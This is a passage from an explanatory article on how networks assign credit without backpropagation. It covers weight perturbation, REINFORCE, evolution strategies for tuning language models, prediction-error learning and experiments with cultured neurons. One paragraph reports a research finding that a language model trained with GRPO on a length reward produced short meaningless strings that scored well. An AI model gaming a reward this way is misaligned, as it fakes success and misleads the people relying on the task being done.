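
compared with η²|g|² for gradient descent. With 100 parameters, a typical change is about 10 times as long as the gradient step, and with 10,000 it is about 100 times as long. Nearly all of this movement is sideways.

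Sideways movement does no harm on an even slope, but on a curved surface it raises the error. Suppose the error surface is a bowl that curves equally in every direction. Gradient descent with the right learning rate reaches the bottom in one step. The best learning rate for weight perturbation is N + 2 times smaller, where N is the number of parameters, and each step then removes on average 1/(N + 2) of the remaining error. Halving the error takes about 70 steps with 100 parameters and about 6,900 with 10,000. If the learning rate is more than twice the best value, the error grows.

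### Nudging units instead of connections

A network has far fewer units than connections, so it can reduce the interference by nudging the units instead of the connections. In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung compare the two methods in a simple network whose output units add up weighted inputs. In node perturbation, the network adds noise to the activity of each output unit. Each connection then changes in proportion to the product of the change in error, the noise at its output unit, and the activity of its input. A connection from a silent input does not change, because it could not have contributed to the error.

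In a network with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, weight perturbation nudges 1,000 connections, while node perturbation nudges only 10 output units. With each method at its best learning rate, the formulas imply that halving the error takes about 70 training examples with gradient descent, 850 with node perturbation and 71,000 with weight perturbation. Gradient descent needs more than one step here because each random example reveals only part of the error.

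If the learning rate is very low, gradient descent, node perturbation and weight perturbation learn equally fast, because movements perpendicular to the gradient become too small to matter. Werfel and colleagues showed this in a network with two layers of nonlinear units, where the three learning curves matched at the lowest of three learning rates. At a rate ten times higher, weight perturbation failed, and at a rate ten times higher again, node perturbation failed too. So gradient descent is faster in practice because it tolerates a higher learning rate.

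Changing one weight at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Each change can be larger, but training then has to go through every weight in turn, so the total time grows in the same way. Werfel and colleagues add that their formulas describe something close to a worst case, in which the error is equally sensitive in all directions. If only a few directions matter, random perturbation can do much better, which is very important for large models.

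### Self-interested units with a shared reward

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the American researcher A. Harry Klopf applied the idea of local drives to single neurons. He proposed that each neuron is a hedonist, for which excitation is like pleasure and inhibition like pain. In his account, a neuron strengthens the connections that were active shortly before it received further excitation. Klopf thought that the whole brain's goal-seeking arises from that of its neurons, but his proposal leaves unclear why what is pleasurable for a neuron should also be good for the animal.

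Andrew Barto's "self-interested" elements of the 1980s are more closely linked to the performance of the whole. *Democratic Reinforcement*, by Stassinopoulos and Bak, describes them as simulated neurons guided only by a feedback signal sent to all of them at once. In 2003, Sebastian Seung applied the same idea to synapses, the junctions between neurons. When a signal arrives, a synapse may or may not release its chemical messenger, apparently at random. In Seung's model of the "hedonistic synapse", a reward makes whichever outcome it follows, release or failure, more likely in future.

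Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, explains why such units can serve the whole network. He describes a family of rules called REINFORCE. In a common version, a unit fires with probability p, and each of its connections then changes by

Δw = α · r · (a − p) · x

where α is the learning rate, r is the reward, a is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it didn't, and x is the signal that arrived through the connection. If the unit fires and a reward follows, it becomes more likely to fire on similar inputs. A surprising choice that pays off causes a larger change than an expected one.

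Williams proved that if every unit follows its own rule with the same reward, the combined change in their connections points, on average, up the gradient of expected reward. This is because the probability of a whole pattern of firing is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and each connection affects only its own unit's term. Each unit's part of the gradient therefore depends only on its own inputs, its own choice and the shared reward.

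Suppose two units earn a reward of 1 only if both fire. Unit A fires half the time and unit B fires 80% of the time. When A fires, the average reward is 0.8 and a − p is 0.5. When A is silent, the reward is 0, so A's connections don't change. For a connection whose input is always 1, the average change is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 times the learning rate, and 0.2 is the slope of the expected reward with respect to that connection's weight. A's update doesn't require any information about B. If B fired only 20% of the time, A's average change would fall to 0.05 times the learning rate, because A's firing would rarely lead to a reward.

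Units that adjust together to increase a shared reward may not reach the highest reward possible. Suppose two units receive 1 if both fire, 0.5 if both stay silent, and nothing if only one fires. If both start by firing 20% of the time, each does better by firing less, so they drift towards silence and a reward of 0.5. To end up firing together, they would have needed to start by firing more than a third of the time.

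Later work on "coagent networks" extends the result to networks whose parts are small reinforcement learners with their own rules. Each part treats the rest of the network as part of its environment. If every part adjusts its own parameters along the gradient of the shared reward, the network as a whole follows that gradient too.

These results require something to compute a reward from the performance of the whole system and send that same reward to every unit. If each unit had a separate reward, it would change to increase its own, which could reduce another unit's. Powers's arm didn't need a shared error because its control systems had compatible demands. The units must also make their random choices independently, given their inputs, and keep a trace of those choices until the reward arrives. Williams's proof covers immediate rewards and some limited kinds of delayed reward.

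A shared reward also gives each unit very little information. Stassinopoulos and Bak used Barto's rule to train a small layered network to link several inputs to their correct outputs. Each extra input-output pair multiplied the learning time by about five. Their own method strengthens connections between active neurons after success. After failure, it weakens the strong ones and strengthens the weaker ones. It also keeps as few neurons active as possible, so fewer connections share the credit or blame. With the best version of this method, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the learning time by only about two and a half. The two networks differed in depth, so only these growth rates can be compared.

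### Tuning billions of weights with thirty trials

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a form of weight perturbation to tune every weight in language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, even though the formula for a bowl that curves equally in every direction implies that the method should be hopeless with billions of weights. Evolution strategies try out a population of randomly altered candidates and use their scores to produce the next generation. In this version, each round creates 30 copies of the model, nudges all the weights of each copy at random, and scores the copies on a set of problems. The original model then moves by the average of the 30 nudges, each multiplied by how far its copy scored above or below the mean. Earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more copies for networks thousands of times smaller.

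The main test was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Qiu and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that vary the model's answers instead of its weights. All the methods had the same number of training evaluations. The researchers tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model but used the same settings for the evolution strategy throughout.

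| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

One explanation is that only a few directions of change in the parameters matter. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of parameter combinations can tune a language model about as well as adjusting all of its parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to just 13 parameters.

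The formula for the bowl shows why this helps. If the error surface curves in only k of its N directions and is flat in the rest, movement in the flat directions doesn't change the error, and the factor N + 2 becomes k + 2. With 10,000 parameters and 20 curved directions, the best step removes 1/22 of the remaining error on average, instead of 1/10,002.

This explanation predicts that larger models will not need more trials if the number of important directions does not grow with the model. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*. They made 240 randomly nudged copies of each of four models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and calculated how much the best of a given number of copies improved on the original. On three sets of problems, extra copies stopped helping much after about 30 to 40, whatever the size of the model. This evidence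 is indirect because they did not measure the full curvature.

Liang and colleagues concluded that the method works because many random nudges happen to be improvements. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that it can keep working when almost none are. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. Early on, many of the nudged copies beat the original, as in Liang and colleagues' tests. Later, practically every copy was worse, yet the original kept improving. A rule that accepted only better copies would have rejected all of them and stopped.

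The method can learn even from copies that are worse than the original, because it compares them with each other. Suppose the original solves 70% of the puzzles, one copy solves 62% and another 58%. In a space with billions of dimensions, random nudges all have almost the same length, so they do about the same amount of damage. Subtracting the average score of 60% removes that shared damage, and the remaining difference indicates which direction was better. Dailey and colleagues also tried nudges small enough to produce some copies better than the original, but the model learned more slowly because small irregularities in the score hid the differences between copies. Moving a short way towards the best of the 30 copies also worked, but not as well as averaging them all.

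Even after averaging 30 nudges, most of the movement is noise, as predicted for random search in high dimensions. Dailey and colleagues calculate that for each unit the 7-billion-parameter model moves in the useful direction, it moves about 15,000 in irrelevant ones. But this noise doesn't have to ruin the result. In their analysis, the harm it does depends on the total curvature of the surface, not directly on the number of weights, and averaging over more copies reduces it.

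The useful movements also add up faster than the irrelevant ones, which are random and partly cancel. If the useful direction stays the same for 500 rounds, the useful distance grows 500-fold and the irrelevant distance only about 22-fold. The ratio of irrelevant to useful distance therefore falls from about 15,000 to about 700.

The drift may still do damage in the long run. *Hyper-ES* (2026) treats its accumulation as one of the method's main drawbacks. Liang and colleagues observed the score rise and then fall during tuning with fixed settings, and they attribute the fall to drift in nearly flat directions. GRPO showed a similar decline, so random nudges to the weights are not the only cause.

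These successes also depend on earlier training. The models had already learned language and arithmetic through gradient descent, and the random search adjusted what they had learned. Small populations can also work without earlier training. Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier with 60,000 weights from a random start, using only 16 copies. Training a language model from scratch is harder. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) did it with a method called EGGROLL, but only with very large populations.

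EGGROLL builds its nudges from fewer random numbers, so each trial takes less computation. A table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights would normally need nearly 17 million random numbers, but EGGROLL can instead multiply two lists of 4,096, which needs only 8,192. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) use a simplified model of the error surface to calculate that this shortcut adds less than 0.1% to the sampling noise for a table this wide. They tested an improved version on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

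Like the homeostat's bounds, the score determines what the search pursues. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Under GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which scored well, unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. This did not happen with the evolution strategy in their runs, even without a penalty. They suggest that the strategy favours solutions that still score well when the weights change slightly, which tricks of this kind tend not to do. The experiment covered only one model, with four runs per setting, and the strategy might still find a cheat that survives small changes to the weights.

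## Whether reducing local prediction error leads to goal-seeking

REINFORCE and evolution strategies both need a score of the whole system's performance. Another proposal, which needs no such score, is that if every part of a network only reduces its own prediction error, the network as a whole will learn to avoid anything that leads to random noise. A designer could then give a network almost any goal by following each failure with a burst of noise. Evolution could have produced pain in the same way, because a damage sensor would only need to trigger the burst, and no part of the brain would need a description of damage.

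### The argument from noise

Imagine a network whose output can switch a source of static on or off, and whose only input comes from that source. The argument has four premises:

1. Every unit adjusts its activity and its connections to reduce its own prediction error.
2. Nothing can predict random static, so static always leaves some error.
3. The network's output determines whether static arrives.
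4. When every unit reduces its own error, the error of the whole network falls too.

Supporters of the idea that reducing local prediction error leads to goal-seeking conclude that the network will settle on outputs that prevent unpredictable input. They cite experiments in which living neurons played the video game Pong and received unpredictable stimulation whenever they missed the ball.

The fourth premise has some mathematical support. Under certain conditions, a network that reduces its prediction errors locally changes its connections in almost the same way as backpropagation, which reduces the total error. But this result covers only influences that run through the network's own connections, so it doesn't cover the output's effect on the static, which runs through the outside world.

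Let s be the incoming signal, p the network's prediction of it, a the network's output and w the strength of one connection. The error is ½(s − p)². If w affects both the prediction and the output, a small increase in w changes the error at the rate

(s − p) · (ds/da · da/dw − dp/dw)

The last term, dp/dw, is the effect of the connection on the prediction, which the network can compute internally. The term ds/da is the effect of the output on the next signal. It depends on how the world is arranged, and a rule that uses only local prediction errors leaves it out. When static arrives, each unit therefore corrects its prediction without learning that an earlier output caused the static.

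A factory manager with the same limitation could trace a scratched product back along the assembly line to the machine that scratched it, but could not discover that faulty products shipped two years ago caused this year's poor sales.

A prediction error does not measure how well the last action turned out. Reinforcement learning supplies this missing term by giving the units a reward signal. *Noise-based reward-modulated learning*, for example, compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards and learns from the difference.

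Once a unit predicts the average level of the static, its remaining error is as likely to be positive as negative, so its corrections point in random directions. This is true even of units that helped to cause the static, whose corrections a supporter might expect to push them in the right direction.

Supporters can claim that the method works a little while conceding that it is crude and much weaker than standard reinforcement learning. Critics can agree with them that errors make the network change, so it changes more while static is arriving and less when the input is quiet. The network will therefore tend to stay in quiet configurations once it reaches them by chance.

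### How far persistence can go

This effect is called differential persistence. Some configurations last longer than others, so the system spends more time in them. Suppose a network has two configurations, A and B. At each step, it leaves A, where it is quiet, with a probability of 0.01, and B, where there is static, with a probability of 0.1. An average stay lasts 100 steps in A and 10 steps in B, so the network spends 100/110, or 91%, of its time in A. An observer could easily conclude that the network was seeking quiet.

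Now suppose there are 1,000 configurations, of which one is like A, and that the network jumps to any of the others with equal probability. For each stay of 100 steps in A, it makes on average 999 stays of 10 steps elsewhere. It therefore spends 100/10,090 of its time in A, or about 1%. This is about ten times the 0.1% expected by chance, but still too little to count as goal-seeking.

If a fraction f of the configurations are quiet and a quiet one lasts r times as long as a noisy one, the system spends fr/(fr + 1 − f) of its time in quiet configurations.

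| Fraction of configurations that are quiet | Quiet ones last 10 times as long | Quiet ones last 1,000 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 91% | 99.9% |
| One in a thousand | 1% | 50% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The engineered bacterium adapted well partly because its circuit had only two stable states. In a network of 20 connections, each with two possible settings, and only one quiet configuration overall, it will hardly help even if that configuration lasts a thousand times longer than the others.

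The homeostat avoids this problem by making no changes while its variables are within bounds. A system that never leaves A will eventually settle there permanently, although in the example with 1,000 configurations it will need about 10,000 steps to find A. A network that keeps adjusting itself in quiet conditions is not guaranteed to settle there.

Most networks drift by small steps instead of jumping. If the steps are equally likely in every direction and their size depends only on the present configuration, the time spent in a region is proportional to its volume divided by the square of the step size there. If steps are ten times smaller in a quiet region, the network therefore spends a hundred times longer there than in an equally large region elsewhere. That amounts to about half its time if the quiet region fills 1% of the space, but only 0.01% if it fills a millionth.

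Persistence can produce behaviour that looks goal-directed when acceptable configurations are common or extremely stable. However, it doesn't direct the search towards those configurations, so it cannot replace credit assignment in a large network with demanding requirements.

### Prediction and noise

Li, Brenner and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-level Prediction and Noise can Implement Flexible Reward-Seeking Behavior*, describe a network that relies on this effect. They call the model PaN, for "prediction and noise". The network adjusts itself to reduce a total called the energy:

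E = ½(s − x₀)² + ½ Σ (x_l − f(W_{l−1}x_{l−1}))²

Here s is the sensory input, x_l is the activity of layer l, and W_{l−1} is the set of connections leading into that layer. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the error in the input layer, and the sum adds up the errors in the later layers. The network repeats a simple cycle:

1. The most active unit in the last layer determines the action, and the environment returns an input.
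2. Each unit changes its activity slightly to reduce the errors next to it, and a small random number is added.
3. Each connection changes in the same way, with its own random number.

The model has no separate reward signal. An observer might call an input a reward, but in the model it is only a larger sensory input. The model is also consistent with the objection about credit. Li (2024) notes in *Adding to and building up very small nervous systems* that the equations for a unit must not account for how its activity will change the next input, because that interaction would not be local.

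The smallest version has two units and one connection. The input is 0.5 when the second unit's activity, x₁, is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Without noise, each network stuck with one action, and across 100 runs the networks took the rewarding action 51% of the time. With the best amount of noise in the activities, they took it 96% of the time.

The networks favour the rewarding action because the rewarding state is harder to leave. When the input is 0, both activities shrink towards 0, which is the boundary between the two actions, so a little noise soon pushes the network across. When the input is 0.5 and the connection has a strength of 1, x₁ settles near 0.5, and ordinary noise rarely carries it back to the boundary. Too much noise weakens the effect, and at the highest level tested the networks took the rewarding action only 62% of the time.

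The type of noise also matters. With strong noise in the connection and none in the activities, the networks took the rewarding action just 6% of the time. Li's explanation is that noise in a connection affects the network only when the connection carries a signal, so the network is steadier without one. The same rule for reducing error can therefore lead a network to seek a signal or avoid it, depending on the type of noise.

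#### Why larger inputs win

Persistence explains why a network would favour some input over none, but PaN networks also learn to favour larger inputs over smaller ones. For a network to keep repeating an action, the unit for that action must stay more active than the others. Suppose this takes an activity of 0.4. An input of 0.5 then requires a connection strength of 0.8, while an input of 1 requires only 0.4.

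The connection multiplies noise as well as signal. With a strength of 0.8, random fluctuations in the input unit add 0.64 times their squared size to the next unit's squared error. With a strength of 0.4, they add only 0.16 times their squared size. The larger input therefore allows an equally steady choice with a quarter of the error from this source. Li offers this as an intuition, not a proof, but connection strengths did shrink during the simulations, as expected.

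#### Tests with more actions

In one test, a network with 30 units in its middle layer could choose between six actions, whose inputs increased in equal steps. Over 25 runs, the networks gradually came to choose the action with the largest input most often. They alternated between trying many actions and repeating one, without any signal to switch.

In another test, the experimenters reversed the rewards after 250,000 steps, so that the best action became the worst. Over the next 500,000 steps, the networks learned to prefer the new best action. They also recovered when the experimenters removed half of the middle units or doubled their number.

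The most complex environment was a landscape with several peaks of reward, where the agent could step in four directions. Its input was the change in reward between successive locations, so, like *E. coli*, it could detect whether conditions were improving. Of 1,000 agents, 908 spent more than a tenth of their time in each of at least three quadrants of the landscape, but an agent that wandered at random could do this too. The more important results are that the agents spent extra time where the reward was high and moved to the new peak when the experimenters switched its position.

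When two actions gave equal rewards, the networks as a group chose each about equally often, but a single network could stick with one for a long time. Li could bias the choice by giving one input more connections to the middle layer. The networks also strongly preferred an action if it temporarily changed the learning rates so that activities adjusted more slowly than connections. A PaN network's apparent preferences thus depend on its wiring and learning rates as well as its rewards.

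These tasks suit differential persistence very well because they offer between two and six actions, each action has an immediate effect, and a large share of the network's configurations will produce the best action. Li compared PaN's pattern of exploration with that of a standard learning agent tuned to earn the same amount of reward, so the comparison doesn't show which learns faster.

#### What PaN cannot do

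PaN has no memory for associations and cannot learn sequences of actions. Li tried to add memory with Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. In early simulations, the connections tended to reach their maximum strength, and performance then collapsed.

Pain is a more serious problem. A strong, steady input attracts the network, so it is unclear how any strong input could repel it. Li tried to make the network avoid actions that activated one input unit by making that unit's connections noisy. This did not work. The network seemed to respond to the average input, perhaps because its activities settled too slowly for rapid fluctuations to matter. Only very strong noise in connections throughout the network produced avoidance, and then the network avoided every signal.

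This was nearly a direct test of the argument from noise, although the noise came from inside the network. It suggests that a burst of unpredictability is not enough to make a network avoid a particular thing. Li writes that "the problem of pain could kill the model".

### Credit from timing

A local rule can assign credit through the outside world if it uses the order of events. Many real neurons follow such a rule, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The connection between two neurons gets stronger if the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weaker if it fires shortly after. *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* (Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami, 2016) shows that networks with this rule learn actions that stop external stimulation.

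In the simulations, two spikes t milliseconds apart strengthen a connection by 0.1 × 0.95ᵗ if the input neuron fires first, and weaken it by the same amount if the output neuron fires first. Suppose stimulation makes an input neuron fire every 10 milliseconds, and an output neuron happens to fire halfway between two of these spikes. The earlier input spike strengthens the connection by about 0.077. If the stimulation continues, the next input spike cancels that change.

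If the output neuron's firing stops the stimulation, no input spike follows to weaken the connection. The connection is only strengthened, so the input neuron becomes better at triggering the output that ended the stimulation. If the output neuron's firing starts the stimulation instead, the input spike comes after the output spike and the connection weakens. Neither neuron needs an error signal or any information about the world.

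Sinapayen and colleagues tested this in networks of 100 neurons. They stimulated one group of ten neurons until at least four neurons in a second group fired while fewer than four in a third group did. Of 20 networks, 18 learned to produce this pattern quickly, after about three minutes of simulated time on average. None learned it without stimulation. The second and third groups both fired more often than before, but at different moments, so the networks had not learned to keep the third group quiet. That group became quieter only when its firing triggered extra stimulation.

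In another simulation, a network steered a robot around a walled arena. Sensors stimulated the network whenever the robot came near a wall, so turning away stopped the stimulation. By the end, the robot spent 43% of its time near walls. A robot that received constant stimulation spent 64% of its time near walls. When the team reduced the constant stimulation to the average level that the learning robot had received, the figure rose above 80%.

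These controls show that the stimulation has to depend on the robot's behaviour. They do not alone rule out blind rewiring, which would also have no signal to stop under constant stimulation. An earlier theory, the stimulus regulation principle, held that stimulation makes a network of neurons try out different connections, and that the network keeps its current ones when the stimulation ends. This is very close to Ashby's account of learning. Sinapayen and colleagues ask why such a network would need repeated training, and why the next round of stimulation would not destroy the connections it had found. The timing rule makes this easier to explain, since each success strengthens the useful connections a little more.

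#### The limits of timing

The rule works only if the consequences come quickly. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2019), in *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents*, put the limit at 20 milliseconds for a minimal network and 40 milliseconds for a simulated network of 100 neurons. Most actions take much longer to have an effect. In fruit flies, for example, the timing rule works over milliseconds, while behaviour takes place over seconds. The rule might still work over these longer delays if the neural response outlasts the stimulus.

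The network must also be able to affect the stimulation. Networks did not learn to respond when the team stimulated them at random, regardless of what the networks did. Learning is also harder in larger networks, where each output neuron receives more internal noise. A network of 60,000 neurons could not learn even simple behaviour. The rule therefore assigns credit only in small networks and for immediate effects.

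#### Cancelling a stimulus instead of stopping it

The same timing rule can also reduce the effect of a stimulus without any action. Masumori, Ikegami and Sinapayen (2019), in *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks*, connected three input neurons to one inhibitory neuron, which makes other neurons less likely to fire. They stimulated the first input neuron at unpredictable times, the second always 10 milliseconds after the first, and the third at random.

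The first neuron's connection to the inhibitory neuron grew stronger, and so did the inhibitory neuron's effect on the second neuron. As a result, the second neuron fired less and less in response to its stimulus, while the third was largely unaffected. Random networks of 100 neurons learned to do the same. A small network needed several connections with different delays to cancel a longer sequence.

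A network with this rule can cancel a predictable stimulus internally, but it can escape a random one only by acting or by blocking the input. This gives the argument from noise some support, although the avoidance comes from the order of spikes rather than from units reducing their errors. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) treats stimulus avoidance as a form of motivation that arises from the local behaviour of neurons. If so, the motivation is only to have less stimulation, and the rule does not favour avoiding a wall over switching off the sensor that detects it.

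### Preferences as predictions

Sinapayen and colleagues acknowledge that their networks could face the "dark room" problem. An agent that only reduces prediction error would do best to find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing would happen that it failed to predict. Animals, by contrast, get hungry, and many explore. People even pay to see magic tricks, which work by violating their predictions.

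Active inference is a theory that treats both perception and action as ways of making sensations match predictions. It belongs to work on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed. *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* summarises the principle as the claim that organisms, on average and over time, act to minimise free energy. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, and a sensation is more surprising the less probable it was according to the organism's model.

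In active inference, the model includes the agent's preferred outcomes as predictions. A fish predicts that it will be in water, so being on land is surprising even if the land is still and quiet. The entry *predictive processing* explains that perception minimises free energy given present sensations, while action minimises the free energy the agent expects in future.

A small example shows how this empties the dark room. Suppose an animal's built-in prediction is that it will be fed with a probability of 0.9 and hungry with a probability of 0.1. For each plan, it calculates how far the likely outcomes depart from this prediction:

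Σ q(o) ln[q(o)/p(o)]

Here q(o) is the probability of outcome o under the plan, and p(o) is its probability according to the built-in prediction. Staying in the dark room makes hunger certain, which gives a score of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Foraging leads to food with a probability of 0.7, which gives 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. Foraging is better because its score is lower, even though its outcome is much less certain. The full theory adds a second term that penalises plans that would leave the animal with ambiguous evidence about the state of the world.

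This answer changes what reducing prediction error means. The animal leaves the room because its model contains a preference for food, not because the room is hard to predict. *The Problems with Prediction* points out that a solution to the dark-room problem must specify which surroundings the organism should seek instead, and explain exploration. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a defence of active inference, accepts that the free energy principle may not explain where preferences come from, and treats them as starting assumptions. Preferences play the same part in this theory as the bounds do in the homeostat.

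Evidence for the theory also becomes harder to find. An experiment in which neurons avoid random stimulation would support the simple claim that networks avoid whatever they cannot predict, but it would be much weaker evidence for a theory in which a perfectly predictable room can count as surprising.

#### Changing the belief instead of the world

A lizard that predicts a body temperature of 30 °C but senses 20 °C can remove the error equally well by moving to a warm rock or by lowering its prediction to 20 °C. Changing the prediction is often easier, and a rule that only reduces error does not favour moving to the rock.

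*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* responds to criticisms by Steven Byrnes, who argues that correcting predictions and correcting actions need different algorithms. When a prediction fails, the sensation itself shows what the prediction should have been, but nothing shows which other action would have worked when an action fails. In the formula for the argument from noise, this is the difference between dp/dw, which the network can work out internally, and ds/da, which it cannot.

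The reply is that a brain may well use separate algorithms for perception and action, but they are parts of one system and it is useful to describe their combined effect. Perception exists to guide action, so studying it alone would be incomplete. This is a fair defence of the theory as a description of whole organisms, but it does not show that units that only reduce their own errors could supply the missing term. Active inference agents usually get that term from a model of how their actions will change the world, which they use to compare plans. Li adds that most such agents need components with separate roles and a target that someone has to specify.

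The usual way to stop the lizard from revising its expectation is to hold the expectation fixed, but this can go wrong too. If a brain region that registers an animal's social status were forced to signal high status all the time, a low-status animal's experience would conflict with the signal. The animal might resolve the conflict by trying to rise in status, or by becoming convinced, despite the evidence, that its status was already high. Real neurons might also learn to ignore a signal that never changed.

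A lizard that came to expect the cold would have no prediction error, but it would be too sluggish to hunt. Natural selection could therefore favour brains in which certain predictions resist revision and drive action instead.

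## Experiments with living neurons trained by stimulation

The argument from noise is appealing largely because of experiments with real neurons. Researchers grow brain cells on a chip whose electrodes can both stimulate the cells and detect their electrical pulses. A computer stimulates the culture one way when the cells respond as the researchers want, and another way when they don't. Several cultures have changed their responses in the desired direction, but researchers disagree about why.

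The neurons may be avoiding input that they cannot predict. Alternatively, the cause may be differential persistence, in which disruptive stimulation keeps changing the culture's connections, and the connections present when it stops survive. In both explanations, the learning happens inside the culture. But an outside algorithm could also produce much of the improvement by trying many stimuli and repeating the ones that help.

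### Stopping the stimulus

In *Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons*, Shahaf and Marom (2001) stimulated one site in a network of cortical neurons with a pulse every one to three seconds. The target response, chosen in advance, was extra firing by a particular group of neurons about 50 milliseconds after a pulse. When that response appeared, they stopped the pulses for five minutes and then began again. At first the response seldom appeared, but after repeated cycles the pulses triggered it directly.

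Sinapayen and colleagues point out that the network's connections started out random, and that the experimenters chose where to stimulate and which neurons should respond. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a reflex the network already had.

Other laboratories found the experiment hard to repeat. *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* (Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten, 2010) describes another attempt with rat neurons. The method seemed to fail in some experiments, but on average the response improved significantly. The training also changed the network's connections much more than a similar period of random stimulation or no stimulation did.

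These results do not support the idea that neurons learn by avoiding unpredictable input, because the network learned to stop pulses that came at a slow, steady rate and were therefore highly predictable.

The timing rule that Sinapayen and colleagues propose is also hard to reconcile with such slow pulses. The next pulse was due at least 0.9 seconds after the response, far outside the rule's range of about 20 milliseconds. The rule could work only if each pulse set off activity that kept circulating through the network for most of a second.

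Differential persistence fits better, though it still doesn't easily explain why the network needed repeated training. *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks* suggests part of an answer by dividing learning into two overlapping phases, a search through possible responses and the consolidation of a successful one. Each five-minute pause might consolidate the response only slightly, so the network would need several.

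An experiment could test the timing rule against differential persistence by continuing the pulses for a few seconds after each correct response. This delay should prevent learning if the timing of individual spikes matters, but impair it only slightly if the connections change slowly while stimulation lasts.

### Choosing the stimulus

Stopping a stimulus can teach a network only one response at a time. To teach several at once, Chao, Bakkum and Potter designed an algorithm that searches for useful stimuli (*Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, 2008). They tested it on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons that steered an artificial animal on a circular field. The animal was supposed to move to a small circle in the middle and stay there.

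Every five seconds, a short sequence of pulses indicated which quarter of the field the animal was in. The location of the neurons' activity over the next tenth of a second determined the animal's step. If the animal moved outwards, the algorithm picked a training pattern from a pool of 660 and repeated it for five seconds. Each pattern consisted of pulses at two electrodes. The patterns differed in the second electrode (60 options) and the delay between the pulses (11 options).

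If the animal did better on its next step, the algorithm added a copy of that pattern to the pool, which made it more likely to be selected again. If the animal did worse, the algorithm removed a copy, unless only one was left. A pattern that had helped ten times would have 11 copies in a pool of about 670, so its chance of selection would have risen from 0.15% to 1.6%.

The simulated animal learned to return to the centre after the researchers changed how its location was signalled. Learning required varied training patterns, chosen according to the animal's behaviour. Bakkum, Chao and Potter (2008), in *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network*, then applied an adaptive training algorithm to living neurons, which reached chosen patterns of activity within tens of minutes.

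In the simulation, the feedback was nearly the opposite of what the argument from noise implies it should be. When the animal moved correctly, the network received pulses at random electrodes and intervals, because the team had found that such stimulation keeps connections stable. When the animal moved wrongly, the network received the same pair of pulses repeatedly. A network that learned by avoiding randomness should have learned to move the animal away from the centre.

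The natural explanation here is that an outside algorithm steered the network. The neurons' connections could change, but the algorithm detected failure and identified which stimuli helped. Researchers can test how much this selection matters by replaying a successful series of stimuli regardless of what the network is doing. If the replay works as well as the original training, the stimuli are enough without the algorithm's moment-to-moment choices.

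### DishBrain

The best-known experiment used a fixed rule for feedback instead of a search algorithm. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultures to a simplified version of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a bouncing ball. They called the system DishBrain. Each culture had roughly a million cells, derived from mouse embryos or human stem cells. The chip had about 26,000 electrodes, and the system could read 1,024 of them at a time.

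Eight electrodes delivered pulses to the culture. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. The software compared the firing in two "motor" regions of the culture. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.

After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random electrodes and random times, at twice the normal voltage. The system then paused for four seconds and launched the ball in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues based this design on active inference and predicted that the cultures would learn to play well to avoid the random pulses.

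The main experiment had 399 sessions of 20 minutes each.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | Main test |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Main test |
| Chip with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | Detects electrical artefacts |
| Neurons that received no stimulation | 42 | Shows the effect of spontaneous activity |
| Random numbers in software | 38 | Shows the effect of chance |

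Only the neurons that received stimulation improved between the first five minutes and the last 15. Their rallies got longer, and they missed the first ball less often.

Kagan and colleagues also dealt with several other possible causes of improvement. A chip covered in kidney cells, which are not electrically active, did not improve. More paddle movement did not explain the cultures' improvement either, because the random software moved the paddle most and gained nothing. In an early trial, results from chips without cells had seemed to favour some arrangements of the motor regions over others. The team found that the system was recording its own pulses as neural activity, so they made it discard all readings taken during a pulse.

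#### The size of the improvement
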